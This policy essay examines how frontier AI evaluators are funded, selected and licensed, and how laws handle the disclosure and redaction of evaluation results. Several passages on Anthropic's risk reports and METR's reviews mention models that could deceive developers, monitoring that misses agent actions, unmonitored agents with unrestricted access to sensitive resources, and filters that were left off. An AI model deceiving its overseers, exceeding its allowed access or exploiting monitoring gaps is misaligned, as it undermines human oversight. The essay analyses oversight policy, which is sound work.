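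The framework also suggests pooled funding, licences, disclosure of shareholdings, and cooling-off periods, during which people who leave a developer or an evaluator can't work for the other, but it presents most of these as things governments "could" do or explore. The firm duty is for each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, and unless the government adds an assignment scheme, the developer will choose which one. Anthropic is proposing a real cost for itself, since the duty would apply to it too. Even so, a legislature that enacted the duty without the optional safeguards would create a market that encourages developers to shop for lenient evaluators.

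### A fund that several developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund so that developers would pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Developers would contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the requirements for assessors, choose them and pay them. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period to prevent long partnerships.

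Koivula and Tlaie put the contribution at about $10 million to $50 million for each top company, based on capital spending in 2025. Five such companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year, or five to 25 times CAISSI's budget, so money would not be the main obstacle. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund with a first payment from its members, who could presumably stop paying.

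A fund would make evaluators less dependent on individual developers. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, all of it from five developers, and the largest pays $5 million under its own contract. The developers then replace their contracts with a fund that pays the evaluator the same $10 million. But if a developer leaves a voluntary fund, every evaluator's income falls in proportion to that developer's share of the fund.

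| Arrangement (invented figures) | Evaluator's income that comes from Developer A | Income that Developer A can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | $5 million | $5 million |
| Voluntary fund, with A contributing 40 per cent because of its size | $4 million | $4 million |
| Voluntary fund, with equal contributions | $2 million | $2 million |
| Voluntary fund, with equal contributions and half the money from government | $1 million | $1 million |
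| Compulsory levy, with A contributing 40 per cent | $4 million | Nothing |

A voluntary fund with contributions based on size barely reduces the evaluator's dependence on Developer A, whose share of its income falls from half to 40 per cent. But the fund makes retaliation harder to target and to hide. Under separate contracts, Developer A can drop a critical evaluator and hire a friendlier one. Under the fund, it would have to withdraw from the whole scheme and cut every other evaluator's income too, which its competitors and the press would notice.

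Making the levy compulsory matters more than sharing out the cost. Developer A still provides 40 per cent of the money, but it cannot choose whether to pay. To affect an evaluator's funding, it would have to persuade the government to change the law or the fund to change its assignments, which would be slower and more visible than declining to renew a contract.

The small number of developers also limits how independent evaluators can be. Brundage and colleagues note that rules for auditors in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. If five developers supply all the money, at least one must supply 20 per cent or more. Getting every share below 15 per cent would take at least seven developers, even if they contributed equally. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that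 evaluators may need other customers. Public money would also reduce the developers' shares.

Under all of these arrangements, the developer still controls access to the model. Developer A could pay its levy on time and then give the evaluator an old version of the model, or answer its questions slowly. A fund therefore needs to be combined with a legal right of access for evaluators, or at least a rule that they report any obstruction.

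Brundage and colleagues mention insurers as other possible payers, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk and so should want an accurate assessment. Business customers in high-stakes sectors could also pay. Koivula and Tlaie like the idea of insurance but doubt that it can work without stronger liability law, because a disaster caused by AI could be global and affect many policyholders at once. Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular payment model because there was so little evidence, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, which has a deadline of December 31, 2026, the companies hire the evaluators.

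### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Garcia and Siegel Singh take the idea of a fund further in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits auditing firms that meet them.
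2. Developers that choose to take part pay fees to the clearinghouse.
3. The clearinghouse assigns an accredited auditor to each audit, with the aim of avoiding conflicts of interest.
4. The fees pay for the audits and help new auditing firms enter the market.
5. The government oversees the auditing firms directly.

A developer in this scheme can't choose its auditor or threaten to withhold payment from that auditor specifically. Accreditation also gives the scheme some control over quality, and the clearinghouse can stop an audit firm from auditing altogether, which an industry fund has less authority to do.

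This scheme's weakness is that its fees are voluntary. A developer can stay out if it expects a bad result, or leave after receiving one. Participation might become normal if large customers or government buyers insisted on it, but then the pressure would come from the buyers rather than the scheme. The compulsory fees in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would avoid this problem, although the draft would not use them to assign auditors in this way.

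Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less neutral. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained agencies' independence and expertise, and that partisan influence has grown. But a federal clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure. Officials could influence auditors' findings by withdrawing accreditation from a firm they disliked or steering work to one they favoured. Fixed accreditation rules and random assignment of auditors would limit this influence more than a promise of neutrality would.

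### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigning auditors and paying them centrally comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

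The existing system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

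The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within about ten days.
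4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported readings were just below it. Under the new system, false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. The result held when the researchers compared audits by the same firms working under both systems at the same time, so the improvement did not come from choosing firms that were more honest.

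Plants in the new group also cut their pollution. The researchers measured it about six months after the last audit visits and found that it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

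The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still reward a lenient auditor with more work if auditors were not randomly assigned, and could bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody repeated the readings. An auditor paid too little would have to cut corners. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately in the second year.

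The result may not carry over to AI. Pollution at a given place and time has a definite level, which the engineering colleges could measure again with the same methods. An AI evaluator can similarly rerun a fixed set of questions, but there is no reference measurement of the overall risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Two careful evaluators may disagree about that risk, so paying them to match each other would reward conformity rather than accuracy.

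The market for AI evaluations is also far smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the experiment. With five developers and a handful of evaluators, the same parties would be paired again within a year or two even if an agency assigned evaluators at random. However, in such a small market the agency could check every important evaluation instead of a fifth of them.

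The experiment also did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the plants in the new group did not pay into the pool. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator with strong powers, while the auditors under the White House accord will work under a voluntary pledge, and more truthful reports may have little effect if nobody has to act on them.

The comparison of firms with themselves is the result most likely to apply to AI evaluation, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. The same people reported more truthfully when they were paid, selected and checked differently. This is a reason to worry less about whether an AI evaluator's staff are trustworthy and more about what happens to them if they deliver bad news.

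### Licensed private verifiers

California's legislature has chosen a system closer to Gujarat's old one. In August 2026 it passed SB 813, a bill that would require a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. These are private bodies that test models or check them against set requirements. In a typical system of this kind, the state licenses the verifiers, a developer hires one, and that verifier certifies that the developer has met the requirements. The state can withdraw the licence of a verifier that does poor work.

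Supporters expect competition to improve the tests. Fathom promotes such a market, and its *Congressional Briefing* argues that the market would reward rigour and continual improvement in methods. That depends on who the customers are. An insurer or a hospital buying an AI system would want a rigorous verifier. In most versions of the design, however, the customer is the developer, which may prefer an undemanding verifier if it wants a certificate quickly.

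Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, which the regulator could withdraw. Licensing fails if the licensing body rarely learns about bad work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board created after Enron to oversee company auditors. It would examine the quality of audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services, so stricter accreditation would probably bring it business.

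Licensing also raises the problem of capture, in which an industry gains control over the people who are supposed to oversee it. *CDT Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's response to the 2023 request for comment, contains parts of this argument. The civil liberties group insisted that accountability could not simply be left to industry. It said that how auditors would get enough independence, expertise and resources was an open question. It also pointed out that audit standards involve value judgments, which should be made after hearing from everyone affected.

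Capture could happen without anyone acting corruptly. Auditors need technical knowledge, most of which is inside the companies, and money, which the companies also have. When a licensing body writes its standards, the companies can send the most experts and the most detailed drafts. An auditor may then honestly check a model against a standard that leaves out the most important risks.

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges the law's scope too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour meaningfully. Making the auditors more independent would not have fixed that. The group warned that a badly designed system might "do more to protect AI companies than people", since a company could point to its certificate after causing harm that the audit never covered. The usual safeguard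 is to have people outside the industry help set the standards, and to let evaluators look beyond them.

### Government staff as evaluators

Government could also do the work itself. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. The US government relies on them to check the security of cloud services, for example. But there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might start sooner than a private industry that has yet to be built, and they would be harder to capture because the companies would not be paying them. They would also have easier access to the classified information that some tests require.

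The numbers give this argument some support. If five developers each released four important models a year, they would need 20 evaluations a year, fewer than half as many as CAISI had completed by May 2026. But testing one model is much less work than auditing a whole company, including its security and the systems it uses only internally. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as versions and internal uses multiply, and considers a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

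*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) supports a similar conclusion. It compares audits in nine industries, mostly in the United States, covering things such as aircraft, radio equipment, company accounts, medical software and the computer security of nuclear power plants. It divides each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and identifies who did each part.

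Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials take a large part in all three stages. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials oversee the auditors.

Frontier AI meets all these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially when testers can see some or all of a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit companies' governance and security and run tests that need only a user's access.

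The study does not show that public auditing works better, because it did not measure the results of audits. Stein and colleagues describe the auditing that exists in each industry and assume that an audit is effective when the auditor is well matched to the conditions. Governments may audit aircraft themselves partly for historical reasons, and nine cases are too few to separate the causes. The comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, though its industries are closer to AI in what could go wrong.

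One objection to government testing is that governments may lack the capacity to do it. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and that the American centre has far fewer resources. Under OpenAI's proposal for compulsory government testing, which Khan examines, a developer could release its model if the centre missed a deadline, so a shortage of staff could allow a release before testing was finished. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, or funding that rises with the number of evaluations.

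Staffing would also be a problem, because most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer. OpenAI proposed temporary tours of duty in government for AI researchers and engineers. Someone who plans to return to a developer after a year is in much the same position as an employee on loan, even if the government pays the salary. Khan considers a revolving door close to unavoidable and notes that the proposal has no specific rules on conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods.

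The other main objection to government evaluators is political pressure. Although they don't rely on a developer for income, they depend on ministers and legislators, who may want a national champion to succeed or a disliked company to fail. The American centre's informal reporting line to the White House has already raised this fear. Protections such as fixed terms for directors and published methods would help, but a determined government can change most of them.

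Private evaluators and officials are therefore vulnerable to pressure from different people. A developer or a politician would find it hard to influence both a government team and a randomly assigned private auditor. Anthropic's position allows for using both, since it wants government to build its own evaluation function, which could supplement private evaluators or eventually replace them. With only a handful of developers to evaluate, duplicating some of the work would cost little compared with what the companies spend on AI.

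### The shortage of evaluators

All these designs need qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at between 21 and 50, and Apollo Research's, which specialises in testing for deception, at 15 to 20. Many of the authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or promote auditing and would gain from a larger market, but they based the estimate on public information about the main evaluation organisations.

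As early as its 2024 report, NTIA described the supply of qualified auditors as essential to robust evaluation and cited a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number ready to do the work. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that the agency's head, Alan Davidson, thought building a well-functioning audit system, including a workforce of auditors, could take years.

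Proposed deadlines are often much shorter. Anthropic's framework would require developers to start using an independent evaluator within six months of enactment, although the company admits a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. The White House accord gives its six companies less than a month after the date is announced. California's bill, by contrast, allows more than a year just to certify verifiers, and Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028.

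If an audit requirement takes effect before there are enough qualified auditors, firms that know little about AI may enter the market and sell quick audits. The few good evaluators may become so busy that they do shallower work, or can choose their clients and raise their prices. Regulators may relax their conflict-of-interest rules to find enough people. In each case the developer complies with the law, but the public gets a report that is worth less than it appears.

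The size of the shortage depends on how thorough the audits are. If six companies each needed a team of ten people for a year, the audits would occupy 60 people, or a fifth of a workforce of 300, which would be a strain but possible. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They think existing organisations and their networks could probably provide the lower levels widely. The two highest levels, which include ruling out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

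This favours starting with limited audits and requiring deeper ones as the workforce grows, provided that auditors state in each report how much they could check. Waiting for the workforce to appear first is less promising because few people will train for a job that no company has to pay for. NTIA also expected requirements to help the auditing industry mature.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to obtain independent external evaluations unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception is fair to a company that has searched and found nobody, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer that evaluators remain scarce, and it weakens the demand that would increase their number. A regulator could address this by keeping a list of available evaluators and assigning one whenever a company reported that it could not find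 its own.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. A long cooling-off period would exclude people who have just left a frontier developer, who often have the most relevant experience. Brundage and colleagues would allow exceptions if the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them. That is a sensible compromise for specialists on a large team, but it is harder to defend for the lead auditor, who signs the conclusions. Each audit needs only one lead auditor, so the strictest rules could be limited to very few people.

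## What developers and governments disclose about evaluations

If a developer keeps an evaluation and its results to itself, outside researchers can't improve the test and regulators can't apply a risk threshold to the score. Nearly everyone who responds to requests for comment therefore supports some kind of disclosure. They disagree about what it should include, because "disclosure" can mean anything from posting a single score on a web page to submitting a confidential file that only a few officials may read.

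### The four choices in a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule has to settle what the developer must reveal, who receives it, when they receive it, and who decides what to redact.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 difficult virology questions correctly. The developer could publish only the score, from which readers would learn little. It could add the method, including whether the testers first removed the model's refusals and how many attempts they allowed at each question. It could report failures, such as a faulty test or a misuse filter that somebody forgot to switch on. It could also explain how it got from the score to a judgement about risk, which outsiders need to know before they can challenge the reasoning. For example, it might argue that the model knows more than most virologists but can't teach the laboratory skills an attacker would need.

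The recipient of a disclosure may be the public, a regulator or an evaluator who has agreed to confidentiality. A regulator may be able to impose a penalty, and an evaluator can rerun the tests. Public disclosure can reach experts whom neither would have thought to consult, and who may notice a mistake.

Disclosing evaluation results before a model's release lets people object while the developer can still easily change its plans. But developers use models internally for months before release, and never release some of them, so a rule tied to release dates will miss part of the risk.

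A law could require developers to publish full evaluation results on the day they release a model and still achieve very little if they are allowed to redact whatever they consider confidential.

### The reasons for secrecy

In 2023, Anthropic proposed making disclosure compulsory while letting companies keep confidential information from the public. It also wanted audits to require only the information needed to verify a system's properties, with strict controls on how outsiders handled it. It warned that exposing proprietary information could intensify the race between developers, help hostile states, and reveal a system's vulnerabilities to attackers.

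The exception for "confidential information" is very broad because a company largely decides what is confidential. The reasons for the exception are better than its wording, but they apply to some kinds of information much more than to others.

Trade secrets are a weak reason for hiding the scores of a released model, because a score reveals little about how the developer built the model, and a competitor can often buy access and run a similar test. The argument for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models, whose results would show rivals what is coming, and for methods that would be useful in training. It is strongest for evidence about how much AI speeds up a company's own research, because the facts that show the risk would also show competitors how to work faster.

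Security is a good reason to withhold details of how a company protects its model weights or monitors its AI agents. If a report states exactly which actions the monitoring misses, a dishonest employee could use the report as a guide. But a company can fix many weaknesses, after which the reason for secrecy is mostly gone, so delaying publication until then would often be enough.

Publishing some material, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals or a list of questions about making a pathogen, would also help attackers directly. In most cases a developer can withhold the dangerous item and still publish the finding. For example, a developer could report that its testers bypassed the filter in 12 of 100 attempts, which would be useful to policymakers but give attackers almost no help. Scale AI did something similar with its chemistry test DualChem, publishing the scores but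 keeping the questions private.

A developer may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing. None of the official reasons covers this, but an outsider can't tell whether a paragraph was redacted for security or to avoid embarrassment. It is therefore more important for someone to check that the stated reasons apply than for the reasons to be sound.

Anthropic has since moved towards supporting publication. Its June 2026 framework for legislation proposes that developers publish a safety framework (a document setting out which risks they test for and how they make decisions), a system card describing the tests and limits of each significant new model, and a risk report at least every six months. Developers could redact trade secrets, and information whose release would materially harm public safety, model security or national security, but only as far as necessary. They would have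 to note the nature of each redaction. Anthropic already publishes system cards and risk reports, so the proposal would be less of a burden on it than on a rival that publishes little.

### What the laws require

Three American states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and sets stricter requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than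 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

New York copied most of this. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* contains the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Its wording on summaries and redactions is nearly identical to California's. It requires slightly more of the safety framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's need only describe how the developer approaches it. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York also differs from California in creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules.

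Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois adds audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. They send most of the information the code requires to the Commission's AI Office rather than releasing it to the public.

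| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | In use since 2025 by companies that signed it |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Full text to the AI Office, and a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
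| Test results | Public summary at release | Public summary at release | Public summary at release | Detailed report to the AI Office, and a public summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required, but developers must say how far outside evaluators took part | Same as California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | External evaluation, with exceptions |

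None of the four requires a developer to publish its full test results. The states require a public summary, and the EU code requires developers to give detailed results, mainly to officials. A frontier developer in California or New York with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to summarise its tests. Its report need only cover details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

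A developer could arguably meet the duty to summarise its assessments, their results and the involvement of outsiders in three sentences: "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. We concluded that catastrophic risk was low. Two outside organisations took part." A reader would not know what the tests were, how the model scored, whether its safeguards were on during testing, or what the two organisations thought. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests has less to summarise.

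The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office their reasons for concluding that a model's risks are acceptable, the results of their evaluations, and samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The public may see only a high-level description.

The state laws do cover internal use. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets by written notice. In New York, the state's new office must agree to any other schedule. In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California and New York exempt these documents from public-records requests. From 2028, New York's office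 must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the office will find it hard to say anything useful without making the company easy to identify.

The laws are weakest on failures that did no harm. Anthropic disclosed a serious one in its August 2026 risk report. The classifiers meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, stolen or altered weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that materially raise the risk. Leaving classifiers off for eleven months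 without known harm doesn't fit any of these. The ban on materially false or misleading statements might apply if a company had claimed that the classifiers covered everyone, but a company that had made no specific claim probably would not have had to disclose the failure.

The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several other uncomfortable items in the report, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. This is some evidence that voluntary reports can be more candid than the law requires, but it concerns only one company, which could decide to be less candid next year.

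Penalties are low for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same amounts for Illinois. For the smallest developer that the main duties cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Such a developer would probably worry more about a lawsuit's damage to its reputation.

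### Audits in Illinois

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois has adopted the idea with a start date of 2028.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. This is accurate in that the state will no longer rely solely on what developers write about themselves. But the audit mainly checks whether a developer complied with its own safety framework, which may require little. An auditor who finds that the developer ran every test it promised does not have to assess whether those were the right tests, or whether the public summary described the results fairly.

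The audits may still give the public some evidence of whether companies keep their promises, which the frameworks alone can't provide. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the act as setting rules on auditors' access and on reporting, retaining and publishing audit results.

Illinois may not require summaries of test results until 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives that year as the start for both transparency reports and audits. If so, Illinois will require frameworks and incident reports in 2027 but no new summaries. This will make little difference if developers publish the same documents for California and New York.

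### How complete the reports are

Reporting seems to have become less complete before these laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, since the 2025 index introduced new indicators and included some companies for the first time. The index also covers training data, computing power and use of the models after release, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company said little about its evaluations.

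*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at evaluation reporting, using 186 reports that developers published with their models, 183 later evaluations and interviews with developers. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside evaluations were broader and more rigorous. The study covers social harms, however, and a company that reports little about bias might report a great deal about biological weapons.

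Both studies count only what is in the documents, so they can't detect a paragraph that a company wrote and then removed, or show whether it would have changed the reader's mind. Someone would have to read the versions with and without the paragraph to find out.

### A test based on the reader's conclusion

Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes a standard for risk reports. Someone with only public information should be able to understand most of the reasoning behind the developer's assessment, and should reach a similar conclusion about the overall level of risk as they would if they knew everything the developer knows.

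Anthropic's standard is better than a list of required contents. Suppose a law required scores on five named tests, and a developer published five reassuring scores but omitted a sixth test that went badly. The developer would have complied with the law but failed Anthropic's standard, because a reader would underestimate the risk. A developer could also withhold a lot and still meet the standard, as long as the missing material would not have changed the reader's conclusion.

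The public can't apply the test because it can't see what was redacted. Anthropic would have the independent evaluator apply it instead. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and system cards, then publish a review covering whether the redactions were appropriate, whether they mattered, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the main claims. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, but developers generally couldn't stop them from publishing criticism.

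METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how this might work, although METR did them voluntarily and under different terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its case on misalignment (unintended aims in a model) with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do great harm, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage if something went wrong. An appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of the models. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

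*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

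The public report conveyed the overall level of risk adequately, since its readers and the METR reviewers could both conclude that the risk was "low". It conveyed the reasoning much less well, because its readers would have trusted the monitoring more than the full evidence justified.

The difference will matter more as models improve. To take some invented figures, suppose a public reader puts the chance that a model could and would attempt something catastrophic at 2 per cent, and thinks monitoring would miss one attempt in ten. The risk is then 0.2 per cent. A reviewer who has seen the withheld examples reaches the same total, but thinks monitoring would miss half of all attempts and puts the chance of an attempt at only 0.4 per cent, because the model isn't very capable. When a much stronger model arrives, both raise the chance of an attempt to 10 per cent. The public reader now puts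 the risk at 1 per cent and the reviewer puts it at 5 per cent, because they rated the monitoring differently all along. Anthropic's test would therefore be better if it measured whether readers reach a similar view of each main safeguard, as well as of the total risk.

The October review also applied the test only partly. Jurkovic and colleagues, who called their review relatively lightweight, compared the public report only with Anthropic's internal version, so they could not detect anything missing from both. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

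### More access and more redactions

In mid-October Anthropic changed its terms for METR. It gave six METR staff access to internal tools and systems almost equal to that of its own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also provided company hardware and office space, and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

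METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

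In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Readers know that METR had unusually good access, but they have to take much of this on trust because the best evidence is missing.

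That would be easier to accept if the evidence had been clear, but METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. One expert team's summary is a poor substitute for ambiguous evidence, because another team might have read the evidence differently. By this measure, the November assessment did worse than the October review on the reasoning half of Anthropic's test, even though METR had far more access and Anthropic had less control over publication.

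An evaluator who works inside a company sees many more secrets than one who reads only a prepared report, so the company has more to redact. The most useful evidence is also often the most sensitive. Better access therefore makes the evaluator's conclusion more reliable but harder for anyone else to check. The public gains overall if it trusts the evaluator, which is one reason it matters who selects and pays evaluators.

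Redactions don't always hide something important. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. One sentence like this can tell readers whether the redactions matter without revealing what was redacted. Any disclosure law could require the outside evaluator to include one.

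An evaluator who sees non-public material can also get the developer to improve the public version. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which had rated the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research as very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In May, METR published its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report. Readers could then see what the reviewers had objected to before the changes.

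Congress could also require companies to publish some of what they now redact. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Anthropic most wanted to keep this information from competitors. If every developer had to disclose it, no company would fall behind by being open, but all of them might learn to build models faster. Requiring developers to give the details to the government and only broad measures to the public would avoid most of that speedup.

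### Who checks the redactions

OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation proposed that developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, with "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. In an analysis of the blueprint, Khan objects that a developer would write both documents and then decide what to leave out, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The annual audit that OpenAI also proposed would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework but would not examine the redactions or whether the report was complete.

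Khan wants developers to file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, so that someone can compare it with the public one. She also wants the law to specify what a report must contain, how often it must appear, where developers must file it, and who settles disputes over redactions. OpenAI's blueprint specifies none of this. Khan still thinks transparency is the part of the blueprint that Congress could enact soonest, because companies already publish such documents and existing laws offer a format to copy.

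California and New York limit what developers can redact but don't require them to file the unredacted text with anyone. Both states allow redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. An attorney general who already suspected something could presumably demand that text in a lawsuit, but nobody routinely compares the two versions. A company that removed an embarrassing page by calling it a trade secret would therefore be unlikely to attract suspicion.

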